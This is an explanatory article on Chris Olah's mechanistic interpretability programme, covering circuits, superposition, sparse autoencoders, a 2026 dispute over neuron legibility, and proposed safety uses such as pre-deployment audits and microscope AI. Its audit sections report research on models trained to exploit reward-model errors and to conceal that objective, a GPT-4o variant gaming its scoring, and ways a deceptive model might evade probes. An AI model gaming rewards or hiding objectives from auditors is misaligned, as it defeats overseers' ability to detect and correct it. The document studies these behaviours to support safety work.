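# Chris Olah and Anthropic's interpretability team on why human understanding of neural networks matters for safety

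## What Olah counts as understanding a neural network

Chris Olah is a researcher who studies what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind today's AI systems. He worked at Google's deep-learning research group, Google Brain, then on OpenAI's Clarity team, and in 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He also helped start *Distill*, an online journal that published machine-learning research with interactive diagrams. Since the 2010s Olah has argued that people can work out piece by piece what a neural network has learned, and that AI would be safer if they did. In this work, called mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by finding the parts inside it and how they work together.

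Neural networks are hard to understand because nobody writes the rules they use to, say, tell a dog from a car. Engineers write a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network gives the right answers. The resulting program works, but it comes with no explanation of what any of the numbers is for. Olah wants an explanation that a person can follow and check against the numbers themselves.

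### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron is one of the network's basic units. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and puts out a single number, its activation. In many networks a neuron whose total is negative puts out zero instead. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, the activation is

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

If the weights are 2 and −1 and b is 0, inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 5, while inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, which becomes 0. An earlier neuron therefore excites a later one when the weight between them is positive and inhibits it when the weight is negative. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layers before it. In a network that classifies photographs, the first layer receives the pixels and the last one scores the possible labels.

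A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve, a dog's head or the idea of Texas. A circuit is a group of features and the weighted connections through which some of them produce others. Both terms took on their present role in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first essay in the *Distill* series known as the Circuits thread. Most of its examples come from InceptionV1, a 2014 Google image classifier.

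The essay makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and that each corresponds to a "direction", meaning a weighted mixture of the neurons in one layer (a single neuron is the simplest case). The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study as rigorously as the features. The third, which the essay calls universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained for different tasks. Olah and his co-authors labelled all three claims speculative. They compared themselves to Theodor Schwann, who in 1839 made three claims about cells, of which two survive in modern biology and one was badly wrong. Their approach depends least on universality. If that claim is false, researchers could still study circuits, but they would have to pick a few important models and start again whenever those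 models changed.

### One circuit, step by step

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are a family of neurons in an early layer. Each responds to a curved line or edge with a radius of about 60 pixels in one particular orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

The layers just before contain cruder detectors for lines and small pieces of curve. InceptionV1 applies the same neuron at every position in the image, so the connection from a crude detector to a full one is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position. Olah and colleagues found that when the two detectors have the same orientation, the large positive weights in this grid lie along the shape of the curve. A small piece of curve with the right slant at any point along that path therefore raises the later neuron's total input. Crude detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path,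 so a line that bends the wrong way lowers the total. The neuron fires when enough of the right pieces are present. Neurons in the next layer use its output to detect circles, spirals and other shapes, and much later in the network, detectors for wheels and windows combine in a similar way into a car detector.

Why believe that these neurons detect curves, and not something that merely tends to come with curves? The essay gives seven kinds of evidence:

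1. A program alters an image, step by step, to raise the neuron's activation as far as it can, and the image that results is full of curves. This technique is called feature visualization.
2. The photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that excite it moderately contain poorer curves, or curves at a slightly wrong angle.
3. Artificial drawings of curves excite it as predicted, while straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
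4. When researchers rotate a picture that excites the neuron, its activation fades and the neuron for the next orientation takes over.
5. The weights leading into the neuron amount to a procedure for detecting curves.
6. The later neurons that use its output detect things that naturally involve curves.
7. Researchers can set all the weights by hand, from their understanding of the procedure, and get neurons that behave much like the originals.

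Cammarata, Goh and colleagues took the last of these furthest in *Curve Circuits* (2021), where they rebuilt InceptionV1's curve detection as a small artificial network that a person can read. Rebuilding is strong evidence, because a copy based on a wrong idea of how the neurons work would probably fail. But the neurons may also respond to some rarer stimulus that no test included, and a long tail of small weights remains unexplained.

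A person might have guessed in advance that a network would detect curves. The same layers also contain neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth colour on the other, which the researchers had not expected and at first could not make sense of. These neurons probably help to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. For Olah, understanding a network therefore involves learning some new concepts from it, rather than only checking it for concepts people already have.

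### Why he starts with small parts

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) uses an example about dogs to defend starting with a network's internals and working towards its behaviour. He concedes that this looks like a strange decision. It would seem more natural to start with the behaviour one cares about and search the network for its cause.

Suppose a researcher expects an image network to contain a dog-head detector. A common way to look for one is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts "dog head" from the activations of a single layer. The network has such a detector in a later layer, but the layer just before it has only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Together, those predict a dog's head very well, so a probe on this earlier layer also succeeds, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the layer represents dog heads. Researchers can find some support of this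 kind for any plausible guess, because a large network computes many things that correlate with it.

A claim about a small circuit is harder to get wrong in this way. If someone proposes that three neurons excite a fourth in a given pattern, researchers can check the weights, and for a small enough circuit the question becomes mathematical. But such claims are narrow, and researchers would need to know much more than how four neurons interact to determine whether a model lies. Olah hopes that researchers could, with enough effort, break claims about behaviour down into claims about circuits. He compares circuits to the axioms of mathematics and to the machine instructions beneath a computer program. Mathematicians and programmers seldom work at that level, but they can return to it to settle a dispute.

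### Code as long as the Linux kernel

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reported that Olah hopes for a process that turns a trained network into code people can read. This would be the reverse of a compiler, which turns readable code into instructions for a machine. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which runs to tens of millions of lines, but in Hubinger's wording it would be "faithful" to the network. Olah commented beneath the post that it was a "pretty accurate" description of his views at the time, and credited much of the thinking to colleagues around *Distill*. On this view, an explanation can be too long for any one person to hold in mind at once, as long as people can open any part of it and follow what it does.

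Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, asked in the comments what "faithful" meant. If it meant that the code always gives the same output as the network, he did not see how it could, since networks deal in continuous quantities and code like the Linux kernel works in discrete steps. If it meant only that the code captures what is important, he was no surer how that would work. He suggested trying the idea on a toy network of a hundred neurons.

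Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah on the Clarity team, replied, though he did not claim to speak for Olah. He wrote that faithfulness is a matter of degree. His working definition was a readable network that could replace the original with no loss of accuracy. One might round some weights or delete those that make no difference, but the team did not want a readable approximation. He answered the point about continuous quantities by saying that people understand numerical algorithms well enough. He added that the team was already attempting Dai's test on a fairly sophisticated vision model.

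Goh's definition is weaker than it sounds, because two programs can reach the same accuracy by different routes. Accuracy is also an average over test images, so a replacement could pass and still differ from the original on some rare input. A faithful explanation in the stricter sense describes the computation the network actually performs. Reading the weights is supposed to provide that explanation, and by then the Circuits thread had done so for a few families of neurons. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, reviewed Hubinger's post about a year later and doubted that inspecting weights and neurons by hand would scale. He also distrusted the pictures used to show what neurons represent. When a search for the image that most excites a neuron has enough freedom, it produces bizarre images that look like nothing, which suggested to him that researchers did not know what the neurons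 represent.

### Neurons with several meanings

The Clarity team's more immediate problem was polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known one, in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that these might share some subtle visual property, because feature visualization showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets separately. Polysemantic neurons make circuits very hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

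Their explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. For example, two neurons whose activations can be negative or positive can store three features, A, B and C. The network represents A as the pair (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows on a flat surface, the three pairs point as far apart as possible. A later neuron reads a feature back by using that feature's pair as its weights and replacing a negative total with zero.

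| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two neurons represent all three features without error as long as the features appear one at a time. When A and B appear together, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three appear, they cancel out. This arrangement is useful if features are rare enough that they seldom appear together. Neuron 1's activation changes whichever feature is present, so anyone who studied that neuron alone would find it polysemantic.

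*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that polysemanticity and superposition are distinct. A network with two features and two neurons could give each feature its own neuron, but it might instead store the features at an angle to the neurons, so that each neuron responds to both. The neurons would then be polysemantic even though the network has no more features than neurons. A neuron that responds to several features therefore doesn't prove superposition, a point that became important in 2026.

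*Zoom In* offered one circuit as evidence of superposition. In that circuit, a neuron that detects cars feeds into several neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs. *Zoom In* interprets this as the network storing its car feature in unrelated neurons to save space. Anthropic later found that simple networks trained on toy tasks often represent more features than they have neurons, as *Superposition memorization and double descent* recounts. Much of the field then stopped trying to interpret neurons directly and turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the network where the work had begun and split some of its polysemantic neurons into cleaner features.

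### The dispute of 2026

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, writes that he and Olah misinterpreted the car-and-dog circuit they found in 2019. He argues that if the car feature were stored among the dog neurons, some later neuron should recover it from them, and none does. He now attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition would require.

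He has also changed his mind about the cat-and-car neuron. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now believes it responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. The 2020 essay had ruled out this kind of shared property based on feature visualization. His change of mind therefore also counts against feature visualization, and lends some support to Filan's distrust of the pictures.

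The essay's figures come from two networks. The first is InceptionV1, which originally had almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, on the same data and at the same size, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. The smaller ones drew coarser distinctions, such as using one neuron for many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things. The second network is Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, for which he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Preliminary audits suggest that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

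These numbers are startling compared with earlier ones. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. The Alignment Forum post evidently reports the same result in more detail: GPT-4 wrote short explanations that captured more than half of the variation in activation for 5,203 of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. But that project scored how well a sentence predicts a neuron's activations, while the new audits assess how many functions a neuron has. These measures can differ because a neuron can have a single function even if a short sentence predicts its activations poorly.

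Much also depends on what counts as a single job. Cammarata's example is a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy" and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all. He calls this growth recursive generalization and counts the result as one job with offshoots. Someone who saw only the responses to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages shift with the threshold for weak activations and with how one groups related meanings, and he offers the whole essay as a working hypothesis. The retrained InceptionV1 is also limited as evidence because its architecture is better than the original's, so its legibility cannot establish what the original network was doing. For that he relies on a retrained copy of the old design, in which the least legible neurons he could find had expanded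 to detect related features.

Others had been moving back towards neurons before him. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as sparse autoencoders do, and used them to trace circuits. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with Goodfire's own technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in those sub-networks raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron studied. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that make the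 neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. The 95 per cent result is less impressive, since a vague description may be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

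In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them on its fellowship programme, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. It adds the name "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. This neuron is polysemantic by the standard of 2020, since its inputs are unrelated, but its contribution to the output is simple. Researchers disagree about how many neurons are legible partly because they disagree about whether to judge a neuron by its inputs or by what it contributes.

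Olah's colleagues at Anthropic still accepted superposition two months before the essay. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, treat neurons as polysemantic and describe a problem that would remain even if each neuron had a single meaning. Layers of a language model pass information to one another through a channel too narrow to keep every feature separate. Two components that never act together can therefore have a large weight between them, and a person reading the weights will see a connection that does nothing useful. If that is right, a person could understand every part of a model and still misread its circuits.

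Outside critics were blunter, according to the same news report. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly true, because knowing what most neurons respond to is a small part of knowing how a model arrives at an answer.

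The most detailed reply so far, inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within Goodfire's limit of a 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In all four families of ordinary models (those that are not mixtures of experts), larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. Google's Gemma 3 needs about 14,000 neurons per token in its smallest version and 286,000 in its largest. Goodfire's measurement had also left out one sub-network that is always active. With it included, the same rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons in Goodfire's model, rather than the 7.8 per cent Goodfire reported. These results don't show whether each neuron is legible, and the group has not yet run the labelling study it plans as a test of the 90 per cent claim. But they are relevant to the length of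 the code in Olah's comparison with Linux, because even if every neuron has one plain meaning, a full account of a single token in the largest Gemma model would have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons.

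## How understanding was meant to make AI safer: audits, design, feedback and microscope AI

The fullest early account of Olah's hopes for interpretability is Hubinger's 2019 post, which Olah called "pretty accurate", although according to a note at the top, it is Hubinger's own reading and Olah may not believe everything in it. The post lists four ways interpretability could make advanced AI safer, in Olah's order of importance: catching problems before a model goes into use, designing models deliberately, giving models feedback on how they reach their answers, and building microscope AI instead of agents.

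### Catching problems before deployment

Olah's main hope was that auditing models before release would give developers a second chance. They would use interpretability tools to check what a model had learned. If it had learned a dangerous proxy, meaning a goal that merely correlated with the intended one during training, they would discard the model and train another. Ideally, they would run these audits throughout the development of more capable systems, as well as just before release.

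The plan assumes that a model can pass ordinary tests for the wrong reasons, that those reasons leave a trace inside the network, and that auditors can reliably find it. The auditors must also understand enough to recognise a bad goal. Hubinger adds the condition that the model must not be actively trying to deceive the tools.

The Clarity team played an auditing game to measure its progress. One researcher altered a network, for instance so that it labelled any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another had to work out what had been changed using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. In his review of the post, Filan wanted to know how well the auditors had done.

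Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a much more elaborate game. Developers train chatbots partly on scores from a reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judgements of answers. A "red team" at Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, so it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, not just 47 habits. Further training taught it never to admit to this objective.

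Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the red team had trained it. Three of them also had a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded. Each made its breakthrough when it found the few training documents that described the reward models' errors.

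The quickest win came from sparse autoencoders, with which one researcher found these documents in 90 minutes. The winning team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until they found one that responded to the documents. Anthropic later found that a plain semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, worked equally well with the same sentence. The sentence and the documents both concern AI systems misbehaving, so nobody needed to look inside the model to connect them. The win is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that this method can extract knowledge a model is hiding.

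Sparse autoencoders had a clearer advantage when the auditor had less information. Suppose an auditor notices only that the model put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for that recipe turns up more recipes, but some of the features active while the model writes the recipe are about reward models' errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and showed that they cause the model to add chocolate. This is close to what Olah wanted from an audit, because it traces a behaviour to a cause inside the model.

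Simpler methods also revealed a lot about the model. When auditors asked it to rate its own personality, it scored itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. It sometimes revealed part of its hidden objective when they began its answer with text that looked like private notes. Anthropic concludes that the work does not yet show whether interpretability helps audits in practice, and it warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. A real model's flaw may also not be traceable to a small set of documents. The game did not test Hubinger's condition, because the red team trained the model not to reveal its objective in what it wrote, but did not train it to hide the objective from tools that read its activations.

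### Segerie's case against auditing for deception

Two years before that game, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety, argued that interpretability was nowhere near able to detect deception. His *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) mainly criticises enumerative safety, the hope of ruling out bad behaviour by going through a complete list of a model's features. He also doubts that a more selective audit would work.

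One of his arguments, which comes from Hubinger himself, is that a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when the auditors look. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, a model might behave well because that is a good strategy under supervision, without having planned what it would do later. The auditors would then find no plan, because none would exist yet.

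Segerie also thinks there are easier methods than interpretability. The first AI systems able to make dangerous plans would probably have to write out much of their reasoning in words, which people can monitor more easily than activations. He wrote that if Google DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a model, it would far more likely have used ordinary prompting than interpretability alone.

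Hubinger replied in the discussion of Segerie's post that detecting deception with interpretability is hard, but that he expects the other methods to be even harder. A model need not write down its deception in any legible form. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that Segerie's inability to see yet how interpretability would help is weak evidence against it, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone knew how it worked. Segerie answered that the same defence would cover any research programme. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* grants that Segerie has three valid general reasons for doubt, but points out that a critique this sweeping has to show that interpretability would fail to help in the vast majority of plausible futures.

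Later evidence has somewhat strengthened the defenders' case. One commenter cites a 2025 OpenAI study of a version of GPT-4o that had learned to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. That version gave no misaligned answers on the main evaluation, yet a feature linked to a "toxic persona" was more active in it than in the original model. Segerie has since written that some of his claims are now incorrect and that interpretability looks more feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. He still thinks his post was right about the field's priorities.

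### Designing models deliberately

In 2019 researchers mostly improved neural networks by trying changes and keeping whatever raised the score on a benchmark. Olah wanted them to work from an understanding of why a model succeeds, which would also show them where it was likely to fail. For this they would need to understand both what a finished network computes and how its design and training led to that result.

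Olah also expected understanding to change the field's habits, much as it would in bridge building. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what to worry about in a bigger one. Once engineers have carefully analysed one bridge, people notice if nobody has analysed the next.

The obvious danger is that researchers who understand their models will build more powerful ones sooner. In a comment on Hubinger's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that understanding the weights of a particular trained model is good for safety, while understanding why one architecture or learning algorithm works better than another mostly speeds up AI progress. Olah replied that the first kind of knowledge may well lead to the second. Researchers learn little more from a typical experiment than whether the loss went up or down, and they could learn far more by looking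 inside the model. In InceptionV1, for example, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, which suggests that adding neurons there would help the model detect such shapes. But he conceded that while his team was working this out, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other tweaks and got much better results.

Olah expected that if design based on understanding outperformed automated search, the harm of faster AI progress would come with the benefit of methods that also help with safety. If it didn't, he expected neither effect, and developers could still run audits. Raemon, another commenter, worried about a middle case, in which people understand enough to build a very capable system but not enough to make it safe. Hubinger answered that evolution produced general intelligence without any understanding, so methods that don't rely on understanding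 would probably produce it anyway.

Segerie thinks the bet is a bad one, because researchers have clear measures of capability but not of safety. He cites induction heads, components that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Understanding them had already allowed better architectures. He also mentions the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional guesses layer by layer. He says its concrete application was a very similar method for making models run faster, not a system for overseeing them. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues describe a nearly opposite and growing concern that much of the field's work has had no practical effect. They propose judging the work by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside interpretability research.

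### Giving feedback on how a model reaches its answer

People who rate a model's answers cannot correct a fault that never shows in those answers during training. If they could see how the model arrived at an answer, they could reward good reasoning as well as good results. This would require them to tell good reasoning from bad. The Clarity team was also working on "model diffing", a systematic comparison of two models in terms of high-level concepts, which could let an overseer track how a model changes during training.

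*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an earlier essay by Olah and his co-authors, had already warned that rewarding a model for looking right in the researchers' display may teach it to look right only there. This would also make later audits unreliable, because auditors would be relying on signals that training had taught the model to fake. Wei Dai raised a more practical objection, that steering a model this way seemed to him a very inefficient form of programming.

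Goodfire has tried a version of this to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. A probe that detects hallucinations supplies part of the training signal. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Don't Fight Backprop* explains that the probe runs on a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training cannot evade it just by rearranging its own activations. The hope is that avoiding hallucinations will be easier to learn than evading the probe. The model could still learn to write falsehoods that the probe misses. Tom McGrath of Goodfire says in the episode that training will inevitably get around any attempt to stop a model from learning what the training objective rewards, and that developers have to change what is easiest to learn.

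### Microscopes instead of agents

A microscope AI is a model that people use by looking inside it for what it has learned about the world, instead of letting it act. They train it to predict a large body of data, inspect it with interpretability tools, and decide for themselves how to use what they find. Olah credited Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen with much of the thinking behind the idea, and Cammarata with the name.

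Hubinger explains the difference with Google Translate. People use it for its output, a translated sentence, which makes it a tool, or an oracle (a system that answers questions). A microscope would be an interface to all the knowledge of languages implicit in Google Translate, so that a linguist could study that knowledge directly. An agent would take actions, such as sending a translated letter and negotiating over the reply.

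A commenter called Gurkenglas argued that a microscope would be safer than an oracle because developers must somehow give an oracle a reason to produce useful answers, whereas a microscope "cannot help but understand". Olah said this matched his own view. Another commenter, Ofer, objected that developers must train a microscope too, for example to predict the next word, so the two differ only in how people use them afterwards. Byrnes thought the safety came from a system not modelling the consequences of its own outputs, which would leave it no means of manipulating anyone. He considered it an open question whether any training procedure could guarantee such a system.

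Microscope AI requires more human understanding than an audit, because people have to learn what the model knows as well as find what is wrong with it. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, so he was mostly betting on the other three ideas. Microscopes might last for a while if the leading group of developers were far enough ahead of its rivals to use them without losing its lead. Segerie agreed about the incentives and also questioned what a microscope could discover. Nobody needs one to find a fact that is already written down, and an AI that has to run experiments to find a fact is acting, so it is no longer a microscope. That leaves facts implicit in the training data. He doubted that people could read anything radically new out of a network's weights, and wrote that nobody will learn category theory by reverse engineering the brain of the mathematician Terence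 Tao.

### What people have learned by looking inside

Games offer a good test, because some programs play far better than any person. Filan wrote in his review that Go players had learned a great deal from programs stronger than AlphaGo, such as which corner sequences favour which side, but had learned it by watching the programs play. As far as he knew, nobody had gained any new knowledge of Go from the programs' internals. Nobody even knew whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the only part of Go that has one. Segerie made the same point about chess in August 2023.

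Two months later, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reported that they had taught grandmasters concepts taken from inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. They treated a concept as a direction in the activations of one layer. To find each one, they searched for the simplest vector that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero with clearly different strengths chose different moves.

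Schut and colleagues then kept only the concepts that were new and that helped another AI system solve related positions. To judge novelty, they compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's positions spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human positions spanned 7,857, although the raw positions were about equally varied. They counted a concept as new if directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than directions from human games did.

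Four leading grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study reports the scores anonymously and as percentages, and the counts below are calculated from those percentages.

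| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but they solved only eleven more puzzles in total. No comparison group took both tests without the lesson, so the improvement may simply reflect an easier second set of puzzles. The lesson failed to teach one concept, which involved playing for space while behind on material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another afterwards.

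The study only partly answers Filan. The researchers used AlphaZero's internals to choose what to teach, but the grandmasters learned from puzzles and AlphaZero's own lines, much as Go players do, so nobody had to read the concept itself. The study still weakens Segerie's dilemma, because AlphaZero explored inside a simulated game and people looked afterwards for what it had discovered.

The best-documented scientific case is closer to Olah's idea. Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente, learned to predict human DNA sequences and the chemical marks on them. With an added classifier, it can detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) examines how. The nine sparse-autoencoder features behind most of the classifier's performance all tracked the length of the fragments, which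 nobody had systematically studied as a sign of Alzheimer's. The researchers had expected the chemical marks to matter most.

They then tested the idea without Pleiades, using a simple statistical model that used only fragment lengths. They fitted it to 81 people and tried it on 25 from a separate group. Its score, the chance that it ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, was 0.78, while guessing scores 0.5. Models based on the chemical marks or on the cells the DNA came from scored about 0.55. Because so few people were tested, the 95 per cent interval for the fragment-length model runs from 0.56 to 0.95 and overlaps heavily with the intervals for the other models. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. On its life sciences page, the company nevertheless calls this the first major finding in the natural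 sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

Other results from biology are mixed. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) reports extracting from a single-cell model a competitive algorithm for tracing how blood cells develop. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features that point to previously unknown candidates for the parts of a small antibody that keep it stable in heat, though experts still had to interpret each feature by hand. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) tested whether the attention patterns of single-cell models reveal which genes control which. The patterns mostly showed which genes are active together, which biologists can measure without the model.

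This failure points to a general problem with microscope AI. A model can predict its data well in a way unrelated to how the world produced the data, and even a perfectly faithful explanation of such a model teaches people nothing about the world. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limitation of the approach. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) is more hopeful and treats a mechanism found inside a model as a precise hypothesis that scientists should test on new data, without the model where possible. Goodfire tested fragment length this way on 25 people and is now repeating the test on larger groups.

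## Enumerative safety, and how much of a model has been explained

Auditors who find no flaws in a model have shown little unless they can be sure they looked everywhere. Enumerative safety is the hope that a complete list of the model's features would make them sure, even about kinds of bad behaviour nobody had thought to test for. It is the main target of Segerie's criticism. A group at Anthropic that included Olah sketched the idea in 2022 while studying superposition in toy networks, and Olah returned to it in 2023 at the end of *Interpretability Dreams*.

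### Why tests are not enough

Olah would like to be able to say that a model will never lie, or never manipulate people. Such a claim has the form

for every input x, the model does not deliberately do B,

where B is the behaviour in question. The word "deliberately" leaves out honest mistakes, although Olah admits that it is very unclear how to capture it formally.

Ordinary testing cannot establish a claim like this, because it only measures how often a model fails on a sample of inputs. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests would miss the problem 99.9 per cent of the time. Nobody could test every input either, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. The inputs that matter most may also look nothing like the sample, for instance because an attacker searched for them.

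With a complete list of a model's features, researchers could check every one. If every activation in the network is a combination of known features, then whatever the model does on an unfamiliar input also uses features on the list. A model that knows about the world has to represent deception somewhere, just as an honest person knows what a lie is, so researchers can't expect to find no feature for it. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) therefore suggested that they might instead show that the features for deceptive behaviour play no part in certain circuits.

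The argument needs three premises:

1. The list is complete, so that no part of the model's computation happens outside it.
2. People have understood each feature correctly, including on inputs they have never seen.
3. Harmful behaviour has to pass through features, or connections between features, that people would recognise as harmful.

Olah called this a "vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of not working. *Interpretability Dreams* presents it as a goal to guide research, and says it would require solving superposition and the problem of scale. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that checking every feature for safety assumes a strong hypothesis, that features account for everything a network does. Its author thinks weaker versions of the hypothesis are probably true and the strong ones probably false.

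### How a sparse autoencoder makes the list

If every neuron stood for one feature, the list of neurons would be the list of features. Olah's team believed that neurons mix features because of superposition, so they needed another way to find them. They could try to train models without superposition, but they expected such models to perform worse. Sparse autoencoders instead recover the features from the mixtures, without changing the original model.

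A sparse autoencoder takes in the activations x from some point in the model. It computes a strength fᵢ, never below zero, for each of the n features in its dictionary. Each feature also has a direction dᵢ of length 1, and the autoencoder tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the strengths, to make this loss as small as possible:

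‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of features, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each set of activations from only a few features. A larger λ reduces the number of features used for each set but increases the error.

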